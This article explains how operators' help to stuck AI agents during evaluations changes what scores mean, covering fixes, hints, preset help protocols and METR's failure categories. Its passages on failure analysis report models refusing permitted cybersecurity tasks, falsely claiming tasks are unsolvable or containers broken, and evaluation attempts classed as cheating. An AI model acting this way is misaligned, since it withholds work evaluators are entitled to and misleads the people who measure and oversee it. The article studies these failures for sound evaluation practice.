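# Helping a stuck AI agent during an evaluation: system fixes, hints and what the score still means

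## Why help during a run changes what a score means

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in steps through tools such as a web browser or a command line, together with the software that runs it. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups evaluate agents by scoring them on tasks. Some tasks take hours or days, long enough for something to go wrong, and the people running the test then have to decide whether to step in. Their decision changes what the score means, sometimes a little and sometimes completely.

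Suppose a research group tests whether an agent can do archival research on the web by asking it for a table of the number of visits to each of a city's twelve public libraries in 2019. The agent works well for an hour, until the browser process on its machine crashes. Every click then produces the same timeout message. The agent has no command for restarting the browser, and it tries the same page forty times. A member of the group notices and restarts the browser, and the agent carries on. Two hours later it stalls again. It has taken "visits" to mean loans, cannot find loan figures for four of the libraries, and keeps returning to the same few pages. The group member sends a message saying that the task is about visits, not loans, and that the figures are in the annual reports. Twenty minutes later the agent hands in a complete and correct table, and the grading program marks it as a pass.

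The group member is the operator, the person or team conducting the evaluation. The whole episode is one run: one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to stop. The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and the loop that feeds results back to it. Many writers call this the scaffold. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does too, and uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hosts the agent and handles grading.

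An intervention is anything an operator does during a run that changes what the agent sees, can do or has time for. The restart and the message were both interventions. The restart was a system fix, because it repaired the agent's surroundings without giving it any information about how to solve the task. The message was a task-specific hint, because it gave the agent information about libraries that was useful for solving this particular task.

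### What the pass is evidence of

How much the pass is worth depends on what the group wants to conclude from it. The construct is the ability that a test's designers want to measure, here archival research on the web. Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so it can differ between two conclusions drawn from the same score. The pass is decent evidence that the agent can pull figures out of annual reports once it knows to look there, but poor evidence that it can do the research alone.

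Two scores are comparable if they came from conditions similar enough for the difference between them to mean something. If a second agent had tried the same task with nobody watching and failed, the first agent's pass and the second agent's fail would not show which agent is better. There is no general rule for how similar the conditions must be. The Center for Assessment's *Comparability of Scores on the Same Test*, written about school tests, says this depends on the claims being made and the stakes attached to them, and leaves the rest to policy and professional judgment.

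An agent's score depends on the model, the harness, the environment and the operator together. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs (the step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did), checked them against published evaluation reports, and collected cases in which something other than the model had changed the score. Adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some evaluations, errors in tool use accounted for more than half of all failed tasks. These numbers come from different tests and can't be combined into a general rate, but they are large compared with the gaps that often separate rival models.

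The operator belongs on the list for the same reason as the tools. An operator who restarts a crashed browser does by hand what a sturdier harness would do automatically. When the operator corrects a misreading, they supply understanding that the model would otherwise have to provide.

### Comparing systems, and finding the most a system can do

Evaluators run agents for two reasons, and each calls for its own rules about help.

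One purpose of an evaluation is to compare systems. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, suits this purpose because if every system gets the same tasks, tools and budget, any difference in scores is more likely to come from the systems. Tindal (2025), in *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access*, quotes an old adage from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the national survey of what American schoolchildren know: "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." Improvised help does change the measure, because which agents get it, and when, depends on the operator's attention and patience. Help could still be fair if every agent got it on the same trigger and in the same words. But a benchmark may have hundreds of tasks, and Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring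 Frontier AI Capabilities*, consider it impractical for people to clear obstacles by hand at that scale. Comparison therefore favours giving little help, preferably of a kind that a program can give identically to every agent.

The other reason is to find out the most that a system can do. Evaluators call this effort elicitation. It can give companies and governments early warning, because what an agent manages today only under favourable conditions may soon be ordinary. Kapoor and colleagues point out that large samples matter for estimating average performance, while finding the upper limit takes a few attempts with ample resources. One of their examples is a project in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at a cost of roughly $20,000. Repeating that project several hundred times to get an average would be too expensive.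 If an operator lets a browser crash end such a run, the money is spent without showing the most the system can do.

Kapoor and colleagues call tests of this second sort open-world evaluations. In short, an open-world evaluation is a long task in a realistic setting, run once or a few times and judged largely by reading logs. They classify evaluations along five dimensions:

- whether the agent works with live users, services or platforms instead of a sealed-off test environment;
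- whether the task would take a person days or weeks, over many interdependent steps;
- whether there is one task, or a handful, few enough to inspect closely;
- whether people may step in at obstacles incidental to the ability under test;
- whether the verdict rests mainly on close reading of the logs, as opposed to one aggregate number over many runs.

No single feature determines whether an evaluation is open-world. The compiler project ran in a sealed-off environment and is still counted as open-world. The same tasks can also be closer to an open-world evaluation or to an ordinary benchmark, depending on how they are administered. OpenAI designed its GDPval tasks for expert human graders, which makes it close to an open-world evaluation, but published results commonly come from a version graded by a language model, which is much more like an ordinary benchmark.

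The fourth item matters most here because it makes intervention a permitted part of the method. This makes results harder to compare. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because with so few runs the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. A single success also reveals little about a typical attempt. Where evaluators can afford it, the paper recommends reporting the best case alongside success per dollar of budget or over many attempts.

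### The CAPTCHA problem

For some purposes, refusing all help gives the wrong answer, because it counts every fault in the agent's surroundings against the agent. If the library site had shown a CAPTCHA, the small puzzle that websites use to keep automated visitors out, on the page just before the last of the twelve figures, an agent that had done eleven twelfths of the research correctly would have failed. In a pass-or-fail table, nobody could tell it from an agent that never found the site. Kapoor and colleagues list CAPTCHAs, rate limits and brittle screen elements as standard cases in which an agent capable of the task fails on something the test's designers never meant to measure.

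A good reply is that agents working on the real web will also meet CAPTCHAs, and an agent that cannot get past them is less useful however well it reads annual reports. Kirgis and colleagues list CAPTCHAs and pop-ups among the persistent failures that hold web agents back even as their other abilities improve. Sayash Kapoor and Peter Kirgis are the first two names on both papers, and the two positions are compatible, because an agent can have the ability being tested and still be less useful with no person at hand. An operator who solves the CAPTCHA gets a better estimate of that ability but loses the evidence about unattended use.

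The case against help is strongest when the operator knows the answer, as in the library example. Even a bland prompt such as "check the wording of the task again" would have told the agent that it had made a mistake, and roughly where, when it had failed to notice this itself. Much of the work in a long task is noticing that one is on the wrong track. Help also introduces a selection effect. Operators step in when a run is going badly, so help tends to remove failures and leave successes unchanged.

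In their survey of earlier open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues found that human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded. They based this finding on a qualitative reading of write-ups that often came only from the experimenters, so it does not estimate how much help inflates results. It does support their warning that a headline result can overstate how much the agent did on its own unless someone carefully documents the interventions.

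### Accommodation and modification

School testing has dealt with this problem for decades, because some pupils cannot show what they know under standard conditions. The reference work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, whose current English edition dates from 2014. The *Standards* defines accommodations as "adjustments that do not alter the assessed construct" and says accommodated scores should be "sufficiently comparable to unaccommodated scores that they can be aggregated together" (quoted in Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025, *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*). Scores from a modification are not comparable in this way, because a modification, as Tindal defines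 it, is an adaptation that results in incomplete or partial measurement of the construct.

Treating every test taker the same is therefore not the goal in itself. According to a passage from the *Standards* that Tindal also quotes, changing the standard procedure for some test takers can make scores more comparable. For example, if one pupil can't read small print, giving everyone small print puts that pupil at a disadvantage.

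Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, distinguishes target skills from access skills, a distinction that also applies well to agents. Target skills are what the test's designers want to measure. Access skills are what a person needs to take part at all, such as seeing the page or filling in the answer sheet. Accommodations should make up for missing access skills and never for missing target skills. In the library run, a working browser is a matter of access, while the target skill is working out which figures the task calls for and where a city would publish them.

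The same help can be an accommodation in one test and a modification in another, depending on what the test is meant to measure. A blind pupil may be able to solve a mathematics problem but have no way to read it. In a mathematics test, reading the question aloud removes that obstacle and leaves all the mathematics to the pupil, so it is an accommodation. In a reading test, the person reading aloud does part of the pupil's work. A paper from NAGB, the governing board of NAEP, records a widespread fear that reading a passage aloud turns a test of reading comprehension into one of "oral comprehension". On that view, reading aloud is a modification, and the score measures how well the pupil listens. But if the designers only wanted to know whether pupils can follow a story, by eye or by ear, reading it aloud would again be an accommodation.

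The educational literature also offers a rough check. Rodriguez and Thurlow trace it to S. E. Phillips, who asked in 1994 whether an accommodation for examinees with a disability would also benefit those without one. If so, the accommodation might not be defensible. Later researchers allowed everyone's score to rise somewhat, so long as the pupils with the disability gained more. For agents, the question is whether the same help would also have benefited an agent that was not stuck. Restarting a browser that already works gives an agent almost nothing, but telling it that the figures are in the annual reports would save any agent time. Extra budget is harder to classify, because it carries no information about the task but can still help nearly every agent. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents whose performance kept rising as their use of tokens (the units of text that a model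 reads and writes) grew by orders of magnitude. Restoring ten minutes lost to a crash returns an agent to its original budget, while adding an hour gives it more than that budget allowed.

The parallel with school accommodations has limits. Schools are supposed to decide on accommodations before the exam, under written rules about who gets what, while an operator may decide in the middle of a run, while watching the agent fail. Schools can also draw on hundreds of studies of accommodations and their effects, but Lovett still warns that in practice it is often unclear or unknown whether scores stayed comparable. He treats comparability as an empirical question in every case. A single long run has no matching run without help to compare it with, so calling an intervention an accommodation remains a judgment.

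We can't reliably tell a harmless fix from a hint by whether it changes the harness or sends the agent a message. Adding a tool that fetches the visitor tables from annual reports changes the harness, but it also gives the agent a hint. The message "the browser is working again" contains no hint. Kettler and Dembitzer, in *Fairness and Test Adaptations for Students With Functional Impairments*, question a similar habit in school testing, where people call a change to the testing occasion an accommodation and a change to the test itself a modification. They suggest going by evidence of reliability and validity instead.

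So the restart in the library run is an accommodation as long as the group is testing archival research. If the group wanted to know whether it could leave the agent alone overnight, recovering from a dead browser would be part of the construct, and the restart would be a modification. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about token limits. A limit that stops an agent early spoils a measurement of its general ability to carry out cyberattacks, but if the benchmark explicitly covers one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the limit is part of what the evaluators are testing.

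If the task sheet had asked for "library use", which might mean visits or loans, the half of the message that corrected the agent would have repaired a fault in the test. On τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated by nearly 50% how often agents got a task right five times out of five. The other half of the message would still count as help, however the task was worded, because the operator did some of the research by pointing to the annual reports.

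## Setting the rules before the run starts

Once a run has stalled, the operator can see which agent is in trouble, how much money is at stake and often what would fix the problem. Any rule made then will be made with that agent in mind. If operators write down beforehand what help they will give and when, they decide before they know which agent the help will favour.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives another reason in its example protocol. Developers should use the protocol's results to decide which safety measures to take, so METR wants a procedure that can be specified in advance and leaves as little as possible to the judgment of a small group. It also warns that developers who rewrite a test after a worrying result will have the motive and the opportunity to arrange a better result. They could abuse rules about help in the same way, by changing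 them once a result worries them.

### The construct and the list of permitted help

The first step is to define the construct, meaning the ability the evaluation is meant to measure, because it determines what help is legitimate. "Archival research on the web" leaves open whether the operator may restart a dead browser, so the written definition needs a condition such as "with a working browser" or "overnight, with nobody present".

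The operators can then list the help they permit and the help they forbid. The list should name particular actions, because people who agree on a general principle can still disagree about what it covers. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, had this problem in 2025, when a company called OpenBlock Labs changed the time limits and submitted a result that seemed to earn first place. Terminal-Bench (2025) disallowed this because entrants must solve the same tasks under the same time constraints. OpenBlock replied that it had not known that changing the limits was cheating, and it resubmitted soon afterwards.

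Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* now defines cheating as altering the benchmark to an agent's advantage or giving the agent task-specific information. The update names some clear cases, such as OpenBlock hiding encrypted solutions inside its agent's program and QuantFlow uploading each task's test files along with its agent, which the company said was an accident. No list will cover everything that can happen in two days on the open web, so the rules also need a default, such as "anything not on this list is forbidden".

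### Four ways of handling help

Most benchmarks allow no help. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source Python programs. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the model gets the original bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests used to grade its work. The SWE-bench data also include a "hints_text" field with comments that people left under the bug report. These comments sometimes outline the solution, and the benchmark's makers have said that the evaluation does not use the field. OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for reasons that have little to do with this rule.

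Terminal-Bench's submission rules have much the same effect. Entrants to version 2.1 must run every task at least five times and may not change the standard time limits or computing resources, according to *Submit to a leaderboard*, a guide for Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark. They supply the logs of the trials that passed, which a language model analyses, and administrators review the entry before publishing it. An agent that finds a solution on the internet scores zero for that trial.

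A ban on help takes little effort, treats every entrant alike and directly tests whether an agent can work unattended. But it brings back the CAPTCHA problem, and the benchmark's makers can repair faulty tasks only between versions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired 19 tasks whose instructions, environments or grading programs were unreliable or badly specified.

Scripted help allows a response during the run, within limits set in advance. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, the agent works for a simulated user whose written brief covers the goal and its background but not how the grading works. If the agent asks about something outside the brief, the user must reply with something like "not sure, your call" rather than make up a detail. The script also controls what the user reveals and when the user corrects the agent.

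Every agent therefore gets a helper with the same knowledge and instructions. Some judgment remains, because the simulated user may privately inspect the agent's code before answering. A completely fixed script, such as a series of hints from vague to explicit, removes that judgment but may not address the point where the agent is stuck.

The rules can let any participant get help in exchange for a set penalty. The best-known example comes from the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Department's research agency held in June 2015. TRACLabs' *A Coordinated Control Architecture for Disaster Response Robots* (2016) reports that 23 teams competed and that each had one hour to get its robot through eight tasks in a row. A team whose robot fell could call for a reset, in which people physically helped the robot. Both The Robot Report and Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots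 falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* put the penalty at ten minutes. At the earlier trials, DARPA instead gave a bonus point to a team that finished all three parts of a task without a fall.

Avoiding resets became a strategy. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues (2015) describe how they deliberately moved their robot slowly and wrote software that froze it when it was about to topple. They scored 14 out of 16 points over two days without a fall or a reset. They consider a robot that needs people to rescue it useless for disaster recovery. That is a good argument for a heavy penalty for resets, because a rescue might be dangerous or impossible in a nuclear accident.

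It is hard to set a penalty for help that affects every team equally. Losing ten minutes matters little to a team far ahead of schedule but ends the run of a team with nine minutes left. The help that teams get for the same penalty can also vary. According to The Robot Report, if a team asked for a reset while its robot was getting out of the vehicle, the crew would move the robot to an area outside the door, where the next task began. Deducting points instead of time creates different problems. Minnesota State University, Mankato's *Human Intervention*, a rule for a machine contest, deducts three points for touching a machine during its run, but several interventions in one step count as one, and a restart cancels the earlier ones. An AI evaluation that copied this rule would have to report abandoned attempts, or an operator could avoid the penalty by starting again.

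For an AI agent, it also matters who decides whether to accept help and the penalty that comes with it. The robotics teams wanted to win, so they had a reason to weigh losing ten minutes against the chance of recovering unaided, but an operator with no stake in the score doesn't. The penalty will only discourage unnecessary help if the agent chooses whether to accept it, or if a fixed rule determines when help is given.

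Under the remaining option, the operator helps whenever it seems worthwhile and logs what happened. This suits open-world evaluations, where nobody can foresee every obstacle, but not comparisons between systems.

### How people differ when the choice is theirs

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how much the amount of help depends on who is watching. Twenty people each used the same web agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for ten standard tasks and ten of their own choosing. The 400 logged attempts make up a dataset called CowCorpus. The agent proposed each action before carrying it out, and the person could pause it or take over at any time, as often as they liked.

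For each person, the researchers measured how often they intervened, how many steps they took compared with the agent, how late in the task they acted, and whether they handed control back. They then used a clustering method to sort the 20 people into four groups:

- "hands-off" users almost never intervened;
- "takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves;
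- "hands-on" users intervened often, also fairly late, and kept swapping control with the agent;
- "collaborative" users stepped in earlier and briefly, and consistently gave control back.

If these people ran a benchmark, an agent caught in a loop might fail under a hands-off operator and pass under a collaborative one. They also mixed system fixes with hints. They dealt with CAPTCHAs and pages that failed to load, but also corrected the agent when it misread what they wanted. Some took over before anything had gone wrong because they had seen the agent make a mistake on an earlier attempt.

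Logging the help does not fully solve this. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, from the task so far, when a person would intervene. The best model predicted only about a fifth of the interventions, and its accuracy of 85.3% matched that of a rule that always predicted no intervention. The test covered just 251 steps, so the result is only suggestive, but someone reading a log probably can't tell when a different operator would have stepped in.

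The participants were ordinary users with their own preferences, not operators of an evaluation, and their tasks took less than two minutes on average. They could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. The researchers also fixed the number of groups at four. The amount of help is uncertain, because the paper's total of 1,476 human steps is about three times what its averages per task imply. So we can't use CowCorpus to determine how far discretion shifts a benchmark score. It does show that people given the same agent and the same freedom use that freedom very differently.

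### Fixing the trigger

A fixed trigger makes the operator's temperament matter much less. The rules state an observable condition, such as a fault detected by a monitoring program, a request from the agent, or a set time without progress. When that condition is met, the agent gets help, no matter who is on duty or how promising the run looks.

Help is easiest to defend when it responds to a detected fault, since a browser that has stopped responding would block any agent, however capable. Requests for help also show whether the agent knows that it is stuck, but relying on them favours agents that ask readily. Guo and colleagues call the inability to ask for help a key limitation of current agents, though they worked with a model that is old by late-2026 standards.

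A limit on time without progress catches stuck agents that neither crash nor ask for help. Operators have to define progress as something a program can count, such as new entries in a results file. Any such measure will make mistakes, such as flagging an agent that is waiting for a long calculation or missing one that is opening new pages at random. Under a stricter condition, operators step in only when the agent has no way forward at all. An example is the "hard-stuck" rule of Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which Google's Gemini played the video game.

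None of these conditions should depend on the operator knowing the answer. If one does, even a neutral message reveals that the agent has made a mistake, as it would have in the library run. If every agent gets the same message after three hours without a new entry, whether its entries so far are right or wrong, the agent learns only what it could have learned from its own files.

The timing of the trigger also matters, because if help comes early, nobody can see whether the agent would have recovered without it. At the DARPA finals, Carnegie Mellon University's robot CHIMP fell during its first run. Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that its team declined the reset and got the robot up again remotely. IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall* argued that such robots ought to work this way, since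 a real disaster will bring problems that nobody prepared for. If the rules had sent a crew to lift every fallen robot immediately, nobody would have learned that CHIMP could get up without one.

Waiting longer to help can also waste time. Atkeson and colleagues saw no walking humanoid get up after a fall, so for most of those robots a longer wait would only have used up the hour. An AI agent stuck in a loop may likewise use up its budget without getting out. Trial runs can help operators choose a sensible delay. Suppose the longest stall from which an agent recovered by itself in those trials lasted two hours and ten minutes. A trigger at three hours would have interrupted none of the recoveries, while a trigger at thirty minutes might have cut off most of them.

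### Who helps, through which channel, and on what budget

The person who gives the help should know as little as possible about the answer. A technician who has never seen the correct table of library visits can still restart a browser, but can't accidentally leak a figure from the table. *SWE-INTERACT* restricts its simulated user in a similar way, giving it the user's goals but not what the grading program checks.

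The rules should specify which channels they cover. An operator can send a message, edit a file or click on the agent's screen, and a ban on hints in messages would still allow hints in files. At the DARPA finals, the penalty applied to physical help, while remote operators could steer the robots as part of normal play. When Atkeson and colleagues' robot took a bad step on rough ground, its remote operators stopped it, worked out a recovery and continued without a reset. The team's record of no resets is therefore evidence that the robot and its operators could manage without anyone on site, but not that the robot could manage alone.

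Budgets and deadlines should be generous enough that they don't decide the result by accident. METR suggests a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. Terminal-Bench set its limits by running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing a level that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

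A limit that is the same for every model can still affect one more than another. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for its Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the limits on time or output length. Terminal-Bench had not turned on a setting for longer outputs that might have helped. Operators should decide on limits and settings before scoring starts, because raising a limit for one struggling agent is an intervention. The rules should also state whether the clock stops during a repair, and set a final deadline so that repairs can't extend a run indefinitely.

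### Dry runs, and then no more changes

A dry run is a trial before the scored run, used to find faults in the set-up. It should use different tasks from the scored ones, or the operators will tune the harness to the test. METR has evaluators improve prompts, tools and training on one set of tasks and then measure the agent on another. To judge whether they have done enough, the evaluators ask whether another team could rapidly and predictably get better results on the measured tasks. Dry runs should test the help as well as the agent. An operator can crash the browser on purpose and check that the monitor notices, that the restart works and that the log records the crash and the restart.

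After that, the operators freeze the set-up. For example, in the part of its leaderboard that compares language models directly, SWE-bench runs every model with the same simple harness and does not tune it for higher scores. It allows only "general fixes to the framework" and clarifications to the prompt. It records each change with a version number and warns that results from versions 1 and 2 may not be comparable because the models issue their commands differently in each.

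Terminal-Bench's version numbers also show whether old results can be reused. If the first number changes, for example because of new tools or time limits, the agents must be run again. If the second changes, the existing runs must be regraded. If only the third changes, for example after a correction to the documentation, the results remain usable. Harbor recommends that developers cite the exact version when they publish a score. Competitions with human teams need more notice. In its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) for the later Triage Challenge, DARPA promises to release a draft at least nine months before each event and to mark significant revisions in blue.

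The frozen rules apply to every system and to the people whose results serve as the human baseline. If a human researcher is allowed to ask a colleague what "library use" means and the agent is not, part of the gap between their scores comes from the colleague's help.

### A sample protocol for a 48-hour task

Suppose the research group now gives agents a larger task, with 48 hours to build a table of yearly visits to 300 public libraries from 2000 to 2019 and a source for every figure. The group wants to compare three agents with one another and with two human researchers. It allows scripted repairs without penalty and a small amount of help with a penalty, but no discretionary help. The numbers are invented.

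| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Construct | Finding and reading archival sources on the public web, with a working browser and computer |
| Permitted help | Restarting the browser or computer, restoring lost files, solving CAPTCHAs, and sending the standard messages below |
| Forbidden help | Naming a source, explaining a term, confirming or correcting a figure, adding a tool, and anything else not listed as permitted |
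| Fault trigger | The browser or computer fails an automatic check for five minutes, or a CAPTCHA appears. The technician repairs it and sends "The system is working again." |
| Request trigger | The agent uses its help command. The technician checks for a fault and otherwise replies "There is no fault. Please continue." |
| Progress trigger | The agent saves no new entry for three hours while no fault is present. It receives "You have saved no new entries for three hours." |
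| Price | Repairs and replies to requests are free. Each progress message costs one hour of the budget, and no run gets more than two |
| People and channel | One technician on duty, who has not seen the correct table and acts only through a logged console |
| Budget | 48 hours of working time and a fixed token limit. The clock stops during repairs, for at most six hours in all, so every run ends within 54 hours |
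| Record | The system saves a copy of the table before each progress message, so that graders can also score the work done up to that point |
| Dry runs | Two 12-hour trials on libraries in another country, including one deliberate browser crash |
| Freeze | The group publishes the rules with a version number. If it later changes the agents' tools, prompts or limits, it runs every agent again |
| Equal treatment | Three runs per agent. The human researchers get the same messages, triggers and prices, and spread their 48 working hours over several days |

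Under these rules, the browser crash from the original library run would lead to a restart within minutes, without penalty. No one would correct the agent's confusion between visits and loans. If the agent went on saving loan figures, the progress trigger would never fire, and the graders would mark those entries wrong. If it saved nothing for three hours, it would receive the standard message, lose an hour and have to find the mistake itself.

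## Telling a system fault from the agent's own failure

The protocol for the library task requires the technician to repair faults, but someone still has to decide what counts as a fault. A dead browser is an easy case. The decision is harder if the agent refuses to copy a figure or loses a password it chose itself.

In March 2024 METR published guidelines on this as part of its advice on elicitation. METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, because anyone who steals a model or downloads an openly released one could do that work. The guidelines therefore sort failures by how easily such work would fix them.

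### METR's three categories

A spurious failure has three defining properties: it has nothing to do with the model's underlying capability; a bug fix, a little training data or a small change to the harness would remove it; and a fix that works on one set of tasks works on practically all others. METR's examples include agent software that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it despite having plenty of its token budget left.

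A real failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more work would help. For example, the model may reason incorrectly about a tricky technical concept or have trouble using information from earlier in a long run. A failure caused by the harness can also count as real if the ideal tools would take a lot of labour to build.

A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix on any one task but may have no fix that suits all tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes on others. An agent may also use one tool too often and another too rarely.

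METR always counts failures caused by bugs as spurious, whether the bug is in the agent's software, the task or the infrastructure. Task bugs include websites that block the agent as a bot but didn't block people who tried the same task. The model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR treats a habit as spurious if attentive people with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and if it consistently errs in the same direction. For example, always underestimating how hard tasks are is a spurious failure, but underestimating some and overestimating others is a real one because it shows poor judgment.

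When an agent fails because it lacks a fact that would help on all tasks, such as today's date or how the tools work, METR treats the failure as spurious, because evaluators can put that fact into every prompt. When the agent lacks a fact needed for only one task, the failure is real. In the library run, an agent that doesn't know how to save a file from its browser has a spurious problem, while one that doesn't know that cities publish visitor figures in annual reports has a real problem, even though one sentence would fix either.

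The rule covers only what a message contains, not when it is sent. "Reread the task before recording a figure" would be harmless if it appeared in every prompt, but it becomes a hint if the operator sends it only after the agent makes a mistake.

The most awkward case in the guidelines is a browsing tool that fails to display an important part of one web page. The obvious repair for this apparent bug is extra code for that page. An evaluator could write such code for every page in the test, which would raise the score without helping the agent on unfamiliar pages. This is called overfitting. To the extent that a repair carries this risk, METR treats the failure as underperformance by the agent. It lists the case among the tradeoffs, which are failures that evaluators may still choose to patch as if they were spurious.

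METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure form natural groups or respond to fixes as expected. METR also warned that evaluators can overestimate a model by excusing a real failure as spurious, or underestimate it by overlooking a spurious one.

### What evaluators found in 2025 and 2026

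More recently, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) distinguishes signs of trouble in the environment, which the agent can't control, from signs of trouble in the agent. The first group includes timeouts, missing tools, unclear instructions and CAPTCHAs, and the second includes loops, refusals and badly formed commands. The researchers, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), advise evaluators to deal with the environment first, since faults there can distort a measurement of capability.

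An operator can often apply this scheme just by checking where an error message came from. But it sometimes differs from METR's. Dubois and colleagues classify METR's spurious failures as environment failures, while METR's list of these failures also includes refusals and fixations, which arise in the model. A refusal can come from the agent and still disappear after a little extra training.

Refusals can spoil a large part of an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 logs from nine models, each of which had tried 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One anonymised model, B4, refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, usually by submitting an apology as its answer. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell from these data whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never attempted, or how many more it would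 have solved without the refusals. Other models gave up less openly, for example by declaring the task impossible or writing instructions for the user to follow.

The nine models are old now, but refusals are still a problem. Terminal-Bench reports that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and answers that exceed the output length limit.

An agent's account of what went wrong is weak evidence. While testing a program that detects refusals, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models abandoned a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that something was wrong with the container, the sealed-off software environment they were working in. The researchers counted this as an indirect refusal. An operator who receives such a complaint should test the container before repairing anything.

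How failures are classified can change a score considerably. In November 2025 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that estimated the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed the agent could do things its set-up didn't allow. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

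METR nevertheless called the procedure "highly biased" because its staff had investigated only failures. A faulty task can also let an agent pass when it should have failed, and reading failed runs won't uncover such cases. Decisions about passes can matter even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts classified as cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The second estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

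Repairing the tasks themselves may leave a ranking intact. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the agents' order barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). Every agent got the same repairs, so an operator who repairs something in the middle of one agent's run can't expect the ranking to hold in the same way.

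### Four questions for the operator

An operator looking at a stalled run can ask:

- Was overcoming this obstacle part of the construct?
- Would the same fix help on unrelated tasks?
- Could someone who doesn't know the solution have made the fix?
- Does the fix tell the agent anything about the answer?

Evaluators first need to settle the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure, because even a browser restart is a modification if the test includes recovering from crashes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to measure each part of a construct separately or make sure that the parts don't distort one another. NAAIMES is an international network whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. For the library task, this advice could mean one score for research with a working browser and another for recovering from crashes.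 The guidance does not formally cover agents, though NAAIMES considers many of its practices applicable to them. For agents in particular, CAISI suggests that each benchmark should have standard expectations about what agents may use and what is off limits. These expectations would settle many arguments about the construct in advance.

The question about unrelated tasks comes from METR's definition. Restarting the browser could help on unrelated tasks, but special code for one web page would not. The operator can often check by looking for the same failure in logs from other tasks. But a general fix can also make the agent stronger. For example, a second model that reviews every answer would improve the agent's work on almost any task. This suits METR, which wants to know how much a model could achieve, but in a comparison every agent would need the same reviewer.

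Asking whether someone who doesn't know the answers could have made the fix guards against accidental leaks, as does the protocol's choice of a technician who hasn't seen the correct table. But this test isn't enough by itself, because anyone who has read the task sheet could write a hint such as "the task is about visits, not loans" without knowing any of the figures.

That message fails the test because it helps the agent find the answer by telling it which figures to look for. Repairs can also give away information. If a technician restarts the browser and leaves it open at the right annual report, they have done part of the research for the agent.

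### Testing a change on runs that don't need it

Evaluators can also test whether a change is purely a repair or also a hint by applying it to runs that the fault never affected and comparing their success rate with that of similar runs without the change. A pure repair should leave the rate unchanged, since these runs had nothing to repair, whereas a hint should raise it.

School testing has used the same logic for decades. Under the interaction hypothesis, a valid accommodation raises the scores of pupils who need it and leaves other pupils' scores unchanged. The US National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes how a council committee commissioned a review of the evidence and asked the reviewers to judge the findings by this criterion. A milder version, called differential boost, allows all pupils to gain as long as those who need the accommodation gain more.

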